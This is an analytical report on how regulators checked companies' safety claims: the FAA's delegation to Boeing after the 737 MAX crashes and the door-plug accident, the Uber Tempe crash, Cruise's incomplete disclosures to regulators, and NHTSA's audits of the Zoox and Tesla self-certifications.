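The European and Canadian regulators each reviewed Boeing's development process before the MAX entered service. The Europeans recommended that Boeing submit its analysis of combined failures as part of the formal evidence, but Boeing kept it as an internal document. Both regulators approved the aircraft anyway. Their reviewers were independent of Boeing, but they either lacked the evidence that would have contradicted the company or did not insist on it.

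A more direct check would have been to put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, give them a failed sensor and all the alarms it triggers, and time their response. This would have required no access to Boeing's source code and little software expertise. When the FAA was later deciding whether to let the MAX fly again, it ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

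## How the FAA tested Boeing before returning its inspection powers

Boeing also lost a more routine power because of the MAX crashes. Besides approving an aircraft's design, the FAA requires an airworthiness certificate for every aircraft that leaves the factory, confirming that the manufacturer built it to the approved design and that it is safe to fly. For about two decades, manufacturers' own employees had carried out the final inspections and FAA staff had reviewed their reports (Michigan Public, 2022). On 26 November 2019, the FAA made its own staff solely responsible for issuing the certificates for all 737 MAXs, and said they would review each new aircraft individually and in person. It did the same for the larger 787 on 15 February 2022.

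Boeing was having trouble joining the 787's fuselage sections, though no 787 had crashed. Some gaps between sections exceeded the limit of 0.005 inches. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), examined why such faults had lasted so long. When a factory starts making a part, it should fully inspect an early example to prove that its process can meet the design. Only one of the seven fuselage sections had passed such an inspection, and it was the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did not do its first inspection until the 534th section it built. Boeing said it might have inspected the sections it built itself, but it could find no records of those inspections.

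Neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed the missing inspections. Boeing lost more than $5.8 billion on 787 rework caused by defective parts from suppliers, so it had a strong commercial reason to look for such lapses.

### The 2020 act

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which mostly concerned design. The act bars the FAA from delegating certification work on safety-critical design features until it has reviewed and verified the manufacturer's assumptions about human behavior, such as Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds. It also required the FAA to stop companies from interfering with employees who act on the agency's behalf, and to convene an expert panel on safety culture and delegation.

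Progress on interference was slow. The FAA issued its reporting rules in September 2022. Boeing had been taking almost six months to tell the agency about each allegation of undue pressure, but after updating its manual in June 2023 it took no more than seven days. Its reports still left out details that the FAA needed to judge Boeing's investigations. Of 34 allegations that DOT OIG reviewed, the FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. Critics quoted by HeraldNet thought the new law had so far achieved "alarmingly little", while Boeing said it had supported the law and been fully transparent with the expert panel.

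### The FAA nearly returns the power in 2023

In August 2023, after the FAA had done more than 900 final inspections, the officials overseeing Boeing asked to return the work to the company. The official who drafted the request believed quality was steadily improving. DOT OIG ran a regression on that official's 737 data and found that the average number of issues per inspection was rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three more issues per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. Inspectors may have become better at finding faults, but a rising count is poor evidence of improvement. The FAA had almost no evidence for the 787 because it had inspected only three aircraft.

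The auditors asked what standard Boeing had to meet. The FAA said criteria existed but could not produce them. The managers behind the request also did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure, even though they thought such pressure was most likely at the final inspection, the last step before Boeing can deliver an aircraft.

Senior officials had not yet approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened it to repair damaged rivets. According to Boeing's account, reproduced in Travel Extra's *One year later*, nobody completed the paperwork for opening it. A crew preparing the aircraft to leave the building then closed the plug without refitting the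 parts that held it in place. Refitting them was not that crew's job, and the crew relied on paperwork to show any unfinished work.

Boeing delivered this aircraft at the end of October 2023, when only FAA employees could certify a new MAX, so the FAA's own final check passed an aircraft with missing bolts. The inspector was independent of Boeing and could refuse the certificate, but arrived too late to see the fault, presumably because the cabin lining already covered it.

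### The 2024 findings

The FAA capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month and sent in auditors, who found that the company had failed on 33 aspects of production at one plant, Fortune (2024) reported. In February the expert panel delivered its report, which Congress had ordered well before the accident. The panel found a gap on safety between senior managers and frontline staff, according to a summary at a U.S. Senate hearing that June. It also thought Boeing's ODA still left room for retaliation against the people acting for the FAA. Of the panel's 53 recommendations, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The agency accepted them all.

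The inspector general's report that October was mainly about the FAA. Over three years the agency had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, far more than the 54 its rules required. But inspectors chose what to examine based on their experience and whatever was happening on the factory floor that day, and they seldom visited outside the weekday first shift. They recorded 107 breaches of the rules on inspection and testing at the 737 plant and classed only three as systemic. One of the breaches they treated as isolated concerned work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. At least three times, the FAA accepted "institutionalized inertia" at a supplier as the cause of repeated faults, then approved changes to inspection procedures that did not address that cause.

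Boeing looks more candid here than it did over MCAS. It had voluntarily disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 non-compliance cases that the FAA handled in those years. The FAA waives penalties for inadvertent breaches that are promptly disclosed, which must encourage companies to report them. The figure leaves out any faults that Boeing missed or chose not to report.

### Alternate weeks

The FAA tried again in 2025, this time with a trial. From 29 September, Boeing's authorised representatives and FAA inspectors issued the certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The agency was then seeking a $3.1 million penalty from Boeing, according to Associated Press' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* (2025). Part of the case was that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX that the representative had found non-compliant,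 according to Rosenblatt's *FAA allows Boeing to help certify 737 Max and 787 planes*. The representative had at least reached a finding that the employee did not want. The events took place between September 2023 and February 2024, so they are weak evidence about Boeing by the time of the trial.

On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that over the previous eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. The trial had run for more than nine months by then, and the agency did not explain why it cited eight. It restored Boeing's authority to certify all 737 MAXs and 787s from 20 July. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that Boeing was "doing much better" (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). The headline of Funk's *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its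 jets as airworthy* (2026) overstates the change, because the FAA delegates this authority to Boeing and has twice taken it back.

The announcement contains no count of aircraft or defects and no definition of "comparable". After the 2023 episode, the inspector general had told the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria for returning the work, and the FAA had promised to do so by 30 September 2025, the day after the trial began. Neither the July decision nor the FAA (2025) statement that launched the trial includes any such criteria. Without them, outsiders cannot tell what result would have led the FAA to refuse to return the work.

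Even so, the trial was a clear improvement on 2023. Both teams inspected aircraft from the same factories over the same months, so changes in the factories should have affected both about equally. If Boeing's representatives had been approving aircraft without inspecting them properly, they would probably have recorded far fewer defects than the FAA did. A trial was also the only direct way to test Boeing's measures against undue pressure, which FAA managers had told the inspector general they could not judge until Boeing employees were doing final inspections again.

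Two equally poor inspections can produce similar findings, because the number of defects a team records depends on both how many there are and what share of them it catches. If every aircraft reaches final inspection with ten defects and each team catches six, the teams' counts will match, but every aircraft will leave with four defects. The two teams might also be catching different defects.

The trial also covered so few aircraft that it could easily miss a large difference in how well the two teams caught rare, serious defects, though it could reveal a large difference for common, minor ones. For most of the trial, Boeing could build no more than 42 of its 737s a month, or about 340 in eight months, which gives each team at most 170. If the FAA found a serious defect on one aircraft in 20, and Boeing's representatives missed half of the defects the FAA would have found, the FAA would record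 about eight and Boeing about four. But if two equally good teams found 12 serious defects between them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven nearly 40% of the time.

Boeing also knew which weeks it would be doing the inspections. It could assign its best people to those weeks, give them more time, or hold back a troublesome aircraft for a few days. There is no evidence that it did any of this. Still, representatives who know that the FAA will compare their results have good reason to be unusually careful, and the trial could not show whether they would stay that careful afterwards. The FAA can check Boeing without notice. Its previous administrator, Mike Whitaker, said in an FAA statement that it had carried out "an unprecedented number of unannounced audits" of Boeing in the year after the door-plug accident.

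The FAA could have tested Boeing more directly by having its own staff re-inspect aircraft that Boeing had just passed, ideally without seeing Boeing's findings. Any defect they found would be one that Boeing had missed. Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026) seems to imply that this happened, since it described "parallel inspections" that consistently led to the same conclusions. That would have been much stronger evidence than having two teams inspect different aircraft.

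Re-inspection also has limits. If Boeing misses something on a proportion *p* of aircraft, the chance of finding no misses on 300 of them is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. A perfect score on 300 aircraft would therefore be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss on one aircraft in 100, or five or six 737s a year at the 47 a month that the FAA now allows. A second inspector looking at the same finished aircraft would have had no better view of the Alaska Airlines bolts than the first.

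### Where inspectors do most good

The FAA's main reason for returning the work is that its inspectors are more useful earlier in production. Bedford said they would spend more time "where it has the greatest impact". When the trial began, the agency said it would put more people at critical assembly stages to check that mechanics were following the approved design, examine trends, and make sure employees could report problems without retaliation.

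The door plug supports this. An inspector present when the crew closed the plug might have seen the empty bolt holes, whereas the inspector at the end of the line passed the aircraft. The 787's gaps also support it, since they began with production processes that nobody had properly checked. But inspectors will only catch such problems if they are there at the right time. Boeing says the crew closed the plug on the night it moved the aircraft, and moving aircraft is one of the tasks that DOT OIG found inspectors could not review because they rarely worked outside the first shift.

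In an April 2025 letter, before the trial, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, pointed out that the FAA had tried to return the certificates in 2023 while its own data showed quality getting worse (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). She added that in 2022 the agency had renewed Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five, and had said it expected to verify improvements before renewing it again. She asked for an analysis of whether Boeing had met those conditions and for the criteria it would have to satisfy. In May, the FAA renewed the ODA for another three years.

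The wider objection is that FAA staff should keep the final check because pressure on Boeing's representatives is strongest at that stage. This has some merit. Doing the inspections itself gave the FAA independence and also let it schedule them, which stopped Boeing from presenting an aircraft without notice and expecting a quick signature. Boeing has since added representatives and hired an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns, but the trial was a weak test of those changes because everyone expected scrutiny.

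These checks have little bearing on the failure that caused the two crashes, because MCAS behaved as Boeing had designed it to and both aircraft would have passed a flawless final inspection. Matching findings at the end of the production line are evidence that Boeing's representatives can recognise a badly built 737, but not that Boeing can tell when an assumption about pilots is wrong, or that it would tell the FAA. The agency has kept more of the work on new designs for itself. When it approved the 737 MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors.

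## Uber and Cruise: regulators who relied on the developer's account

When Uber and Cruise began running self-driving cars on American streets, no federal agency reviewed their designs the way the FAA reviews Boeing's. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets standards for new cars and can order recalls, had no standard for automated driving and instead invited developers to describe their own safety work.

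### The voluntary safety self-assessment

NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, issued in September 2017, lists 12 subjects for developers to consider, including how the car detects objects, how the developer tests it, and what the car does after a crash. NHTSA encouraged each developer to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment stating, for each subject, either that it had considered the subject or that the subject did not apply. The agency asked for "concise information" and said the assessment would let companies "showcase their approach to safety" without giving away secrets.

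Developers did not have to file an assessment or delay testing until they had filed one. NHTSA did not approve the assessments or publish any evaluation of them, and it strongly encouraged states not to write the guidance into law. This arrangement was weaker than self-certification because developers did not have to claim that their systems met any standard. A developer could truthfully write that it had considered pedestrian detection even if its software was bad at detecting pedestrians.

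The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, examined a crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that only 16 developers had filed self-assessments by November 2019, while California alone had approved 62 for testing. Uber filed its self-assessment more than seven months after the crash.

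The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) declined in a March 2020 letter, saying that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to judge such information and that the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. The objection has some merit, because an agency that cannot say what a good answer looks like may collect documents without being able to judge them. But a reviewer can notice that an answer is missing without a complete standard, and Pennsylvania had already managed without an agreed one. It published its own testing guidance in July 2018, and its officials asked all six companies that applied for more documents or clarification before granting a permit.

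### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo XC90, was approaching at 44 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The system tracked her from then until the crash but failed to predict where she was going.

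Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other", and predicted each object's path from its category and earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever the software changed an object's category, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It treated anything in the "other" category as stationary. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only for someone it had tracked continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

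| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
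| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software registers an emergency |

A few consecutive positions would have shown Herzberg moving sideways towards the car's lane, but each change of category threw them away.

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second in an emergency before braking hard, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Uber relied on the operator to step in if the danger was real, but the car gave her no warning when the wait began. After that second, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

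The delay was probably not the decisive fault. Uber capped the car's braking at 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase at 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching full braking from nothing would have taken 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 were left. By a rough calculation, a car with those limits and no delay would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The software had wasted far more time in the preceding 4.4 seconds.

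The XC90 came from the factory with automatic braking that could detect pedestrians and might well have spared Herzberg. Uber turned this system off whenever its own was driving, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a track test using a dummy with a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

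The remaining safeguard was the operator, who had completed the same route 73 times. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to respond, and the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber should have expected such inattention, since people are very poor at monitoring machines that seldom fail.

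Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. After a new tablet made it easier to record the car's mistakes, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, usually because someone had reported a problem, they found operators on their phones. Uber caught 18 operators this way between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them.

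### No safety manager and no application form

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management. The division had a drug-testing policy but never tested this operator, even after the crash. The NTSB concluded that an inadequate safety culture led to poor supervision of operators and poor assessment of risk.

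Uber knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Yet Uber did not design its software to account for jaywalkers, much as Boeing did not make MCAS safer after the test pilot had trouble in its simulator.

Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, but these gave little warning because another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of them.

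Nobody outside Uber had checked any of this before the crash. Arizona let companies test self-driving cars with a person inside under the same rules as ordinary cars, without applying for approval. From 1 March 2018, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement, but the state had no process for checking it. Uber sent no statement because its cars always carried an operator. Uber also broke no federal rule by turning off Volvo's automatic braking system, since the rules did not require cars to have one.

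The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. It recommended that the state require developers to apply before testing and have a group of experts evaluate their plans for managing risk. Such a group could have found much of what was wrong at Uber without reading any code, by asking who was in charge of safety, what would happen if the operator looked away, and how the car would respond to a pedestrian crossing mid-block. These questions are easier to think of after the crash. The NTSB also acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether such state rules improve safety.

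Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, gave investigators comprehensive data from the car, and commissioned an outside review. When it resumed testing in December 2018, each car had two people in it and a camera that raised an alarm if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had removed the one-second delay, changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and programmed it to account for jaywalkers. Uber had also moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. The conflict that had justified switching that system off therefore took months at most to solve.

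In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed this fault but weak evidence about other faults, because the engineers knew exactly what the test would contain. The organisational changes probably mattered more. Uber created a separate safety department, hired people with long experience to lead it, and began building a safety management system that it expected to finish by 2024. It also restricted testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. The NTSB said only that these measures began to address the deficiencies.

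### What the Cruise car did

California already had the kind of permit system the NTSB wanted for Arizona. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) reviewed applications and could ask for more evidence before letting a company test. Cruise, a San Francisco company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), had received permits under that system and was charging passengers for driverless rides by June 2022.

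On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

The police considered the Nissan driver most at fault, but Cruise was responsible for the second movement. Cruise's car had wrongly labelled the impact as a side collision and begun to pull over, according to Fortune (2024). Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump. NHTSA's 2017 guidance lists moving to a safe place off the road among the things a car might do after a crash, so Cruise could have described this behaviour in a self-assessment as a safety feature. The car could have travelled up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to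 stop, but it stopped after 20 feet because it detected interference with a tyre.

The next day, Cruise's safety and engineering staff asked whether the company should ground its fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Cruise later recalled its cars over the fault.

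### What Cruise told each audience

The fullest account of the next few weeks comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's passenger services. An engineer had told colleagues about the dragging by 3:45 a.m., and senior leaders discussed it at a meeting three hours later. More than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed its first official. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging at these briefings, let it "speak for itself", and answer any questions.

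| Audience | What Cruise showed | What it said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The full video, over a poor connection | Nothing |
| NHTSA | Part of the video, which kept freezing | Nothing in the meeting; it sent the full video that afternoon |
| California DMV | Disputed; the DMV says the footage ended when the car first stopped | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without problems | Discussed it fully, by Cruise employees' account |
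| Public Utilities Commission | Nothing; employees say it declined an offer to see the video | Did not volunteer it, according to the commission |
| Reporters | A clip that ended at about the moment the Cruise car hit her | Nothing; it told them that the car had stopped at once |

Cruise prepared to disclose the dragging at its NHTSA briefing but failed to do so. According to notes of the preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it. During the briefing the video kept cutting out, and the presenter paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. The officials did not ask about the dragging because they had not seen it, and Cruise's staff did not bring it up.

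Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours later. But an hour after that, it submitted a written crash report that also left out the dragging. The federal reporting rule, introduced in 2021, called for a description of what happened before, during and after the crash. The paralegal who drafted the report did not know about the dragging. He sent the draft for approval to the deputy general counsel who had called the dragging the biggest issue, and nobody discussed adding it. In a second report a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It finally mentioned the dragging in its third report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to do so.

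Accounts differ on whether Cruise played the full version of the video at its DMV briefing. Most of the Cruise employees who attended remembered that it had, one agreed with the DMV that it had not, and an examination of the presenter's computer did not resolve the question. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full version, but rightly added that this did not matter because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging. Two employees who were not at the briefing had heard that a colleague who was there expressed relief afterwards that the officials had not noticed. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

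Cruise was understandably aggrieved by early news stories that said its car had caused the accident and left out the Nissan. Its leaders became fixated on correcting these stories, which explains why they showed reporters the Nissan's part in the crash. But this does not excuse the company's press staff, who kept saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian" for hours after senior members of the team knew that this was misleading.

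Luu, an engineer who published detailed notes on the law firm's report, thinks such behaviour is normal at technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. If so, a regulator who takes over responsibility for a technology company's product should not assume that its staff will volunteer bad news, even when they do not think they are hiding anything.

### A review that Cruise paid for

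Cruise described Quinn Emanuel's work as a third-party review, which overstates the firm's independence. Its clients were Cruise and GM, who set the questions, and it marked its report as protected by attorney-client privilege. For these reasons the review does not qualify as external verification, although the firm had excellent access to evidence. Its lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, and could see anything they asked for.

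Much of what they found was damaging to Cruise, which had paid them. They published embarrassing internal messages, rejected the company's explanation for the incomplete crash reports, and blamed "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. A company has little reason to pay for false accusations against itself, so the chronology is probably reliable on these points.

The report's gaps are mostly where the clients might have preferred them. The lawyers did not interview any regulators, so their account of the disputed meetings rests mainly on Cruise's employees and documents. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's, and barely covers dealings between the two companies. One of the few dealings it describes, GM's pressure on Cruise to correct the crash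 report, reflects well on GM.

Investigators also could not interview some witnesses. Cruise laid off staff during the review, and several people who had been at the scene or monitoring the car remotely then declined to speak or did not reply. According to notes Cruise had taken earlier, one remote worker said that you could "see and hear the bumps". Fortune noted that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw that evening.

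Quinn Emanuel left the assessment of the cars' safety to engineers. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause of the crash, and published Exponent's analysis as an appendix with confidential business information removed. Such redactions are common and often justified, but they prevented outside engineers from fully checking the reasoning. Exponent's assignment also covered only one crash, so even a sound analysis would not show whether Cruise was good at finding other faults.

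Quinn Emanuel said that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. Cruise's conduct supports this finding, since it sent NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging openly with the city's police and fire departments. People running a careful cover-up would be unlikely to do either. But this was also the finding that most helped the firm's clients, because the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations, as Smart Cities Dive reported, by the time Cruise published the 195-page report in January 2024.

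The law firm's account did not hold up well. In November 2024, in a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Companies negotiate the wording of such agreements, and the admission does not show what each employee was thinking, but it goes well beyond the poor judgement and bad internet connections that the law firm described.

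The other fines were also small for a company of this size. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the incomplete crash reports, and the California Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, bringing the total for all three to about $2.1 million. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise far more. Vogt resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December 2023 it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

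### Skill in Tempe, candour in San Francisco

Uber's failure in Tempe was a failure of competence. Its software could not cope with an ordinary hazard, and its managers had removed the two backups most likely to compensate for that weakness. Investigators had the company's data and did not accuse it of hiding anything. Anyone who examined the organisation before the crash would have had a fair chance of seeing that it was not ready.

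Cruise's car had an engineering fault too, and a good examiner might have found it by asking what the car does after hitting someone it can no longer see. But the crash alone does not explain how Cruise lost its permits. Its engineers worked out within hours that the car had dragged the woman, and told their superiors. The failure came when other employees had to report this to officials, and testing the engineers' skill would not have predicted it. If anything, high marks for engineering would have encouraged officials to trust Cruise's briefings.

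The remedy for this is access to the original records. NHTSA officials noticed the dragging when they watched the file themselves, while other officials depended on what Cruise chose to show them. At the scene, police let Cruise take the car away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging. The full video was still on the car, and Cruise did not yet have it. The DMV did not ask for footage from all nine cameras until 10 October, a week after its first briefing, and Cruise waited until a meeting three days later to show officials what it thought they had asked for. If California had required companies to hand over the complete recording after any crash that injured someone, the DMV would not have had to rely on Cruise's internet connection to see the video or on Cruise to be open about what happened.

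## Tesla and Zoox: certifying a car without a steering wheel

Uber's test cars were built as ordinary Volvos with steering wheels and pedals, so federal equipment standards posed no problem when Uber added its own software. A company designing a car that only software will drive can leave those parts out, but some of the standards require them. Tesla and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox each built a car without them and declared that it met the standards, and NHTSA asked both companies to explain how.

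### What a certificate covers

American law forbids anyone to make or sell a new car unless it meets all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and its manufacturer has certified that it does. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, lights and airbags. The manufacturer does not have to show NHTSA a car or a test report first, but the agency can later buy and test a car, inspect one at the company's premises, or order the company to hand over the data behind the certification.

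A manufacturer may not issue a certificate if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect. A careful company can therefore issue a false or misleading certificate without breaking this rule, so NHTSA has reason to ask how the company reached its conclusion as well as whether it is right.

None of the standards tests how well software drives. A braking test measures how far the car travels after the brakes are applied, so software that never notices pedestrians would not affect the result. Uber's Volvo could meet every equipment standard and still fail to recognize that Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, from July 2026, the agency is still developing its first standards for automated driving.

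A manufacturer whose design cannot meet a standard can ask for an exemption. NHTSA can let a company run particular vehicles for research or demonstration. Under its Part 555 regulations, it can also allow a limited number into commercial use for two or three years, for example if the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies.

| Route | Who decides before the car goes into use | Fares | Number of cars |
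|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The manufacturer | Allowed | No limit |
| Demonstration exemption, on Zoox's terms | NHTSA | Not allowed | Only those NHTSA lists |
| Part 555 exemption, on Zoox's terms | NHTSA, after public comment | Allowed | 2,500 a year for two years |

### Zoox certifies first and applies later

Zoox's car can drive in either direction, and its passengers sit in two rows facing each other. On 30 June 2022 the company certified that the car met every applicable standard, and it soon announced this in a press release. Published material showing the car led NHTSA to suspect that the car did not comply. NHTSA (2025) later called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the car instead of seeking an exemption.

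In September 2022 NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain the basis for its certificate. Zoox replied in November, and the following March the agency opened an audit query, an investigation into the process and technical data behind a certificate. The agency wanted to know how far Zoox had relied on "unilaterally developed test procedures" and on its own decisions that some standards did not apply (NHTSA, 2023). A company can make mistakes in either way without lying, and one that designs, runs and grades its own test may well get the result it expected.

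NHTSA staff then inspected two of the cars. In December 2024, almost two and a half years after Zoox issued the certificate, they sent the company a report listing multiple apparent failures to comply. Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption in June 2025. On 4 August, NHTSA granted it and closed the investigation, which by then covered 64 cars, but Zoox had to cover up or remove any statement that its cars met all the applicable standards.

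That was part of one of the 28 conditions in NHTSA's permission letter (2025). Zoox could not earn fares. It could run no more than 50 of the cars at once until it had filed a month's reports and met the agency to discuss them. It had to keep the cars off the road in heavy rain or in winds above 25 mph. It also had to tell NHTSA about any crash within one business day and supply video of the entire event as soon as practicable. Under a similar condition in 2023, Cruise would have had to hand over the footage of the dragging, regardless of what its staff chose to mention in meetings.

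To charge passengers, Zoox needed a Part 555 exemption as well. NHTSA (2026) published the company's application in March 2026 and invited comments on its merits and on what conditions to attach. At the end of July, NHTSA (2026) granted exemptions from parts of eight standards, covering wipers, defrosters, lights, rear visibility, brakes, window glass and the protection of occupants in a crash. Some of these requirements have little purpose in a car without a driver. Wipers, for example, keep the windscreen clear so that a driver can see the road.

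NHTSA found that Zoox's car was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the equipment exceeded the equivalent requirements, but that the agency still wanted to be sure the software would drive properly (Roy, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*). Zoox is not allowed to sell the cars to the public.

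The conditions are mostly about driving. *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists trained remote assistants who must be available at all times, a ban on driving in bad weather, and monthly reports on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and driving system disengagements. Zoox must also tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases. The agency can change or withdraw the permission, and can order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent danger.

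NHTSA had a recent reason to watch the software. On 8 July, about three weeks before the approval, Zoox reported a recall of 105 driving systems because they might fail to detect heavy smoke and could drive into an emergency scene, according to NHTSA's recall notice (2026). An inspection of the car's brakes and mirrors would not have found this fault. Zoox had updated the software.

Zoox's engineering held up better than its legal certification. By 2026 NHTSA agreed that the car was as safe as one that met the standards. Zoox had presumably believed this all along, although the design may have changed over the previous four years. But Zoox had certified that the car met the standards, and inspectors apparently found that it did not.

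### The Cybercab query

Tesla took the same risk with far more cars. On 3 September 2026 it began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable standards and that it planned to add cars and locations. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened audit query AQ26002 the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. As with Zoox, the agency asked what process and data supported the certification, and to what extent Tesla had decided that certain standards did not apply.

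A week later NHTSA issued a special order, a legal demand containing 21 requests. Tesla had until 30 September to respond, and a responsible officer of the company had to swear that the answers were complete and accurate. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) gives the maximum penalty for failing to answer fully and truthfully as $139 million. That is more than 90 times what Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports.

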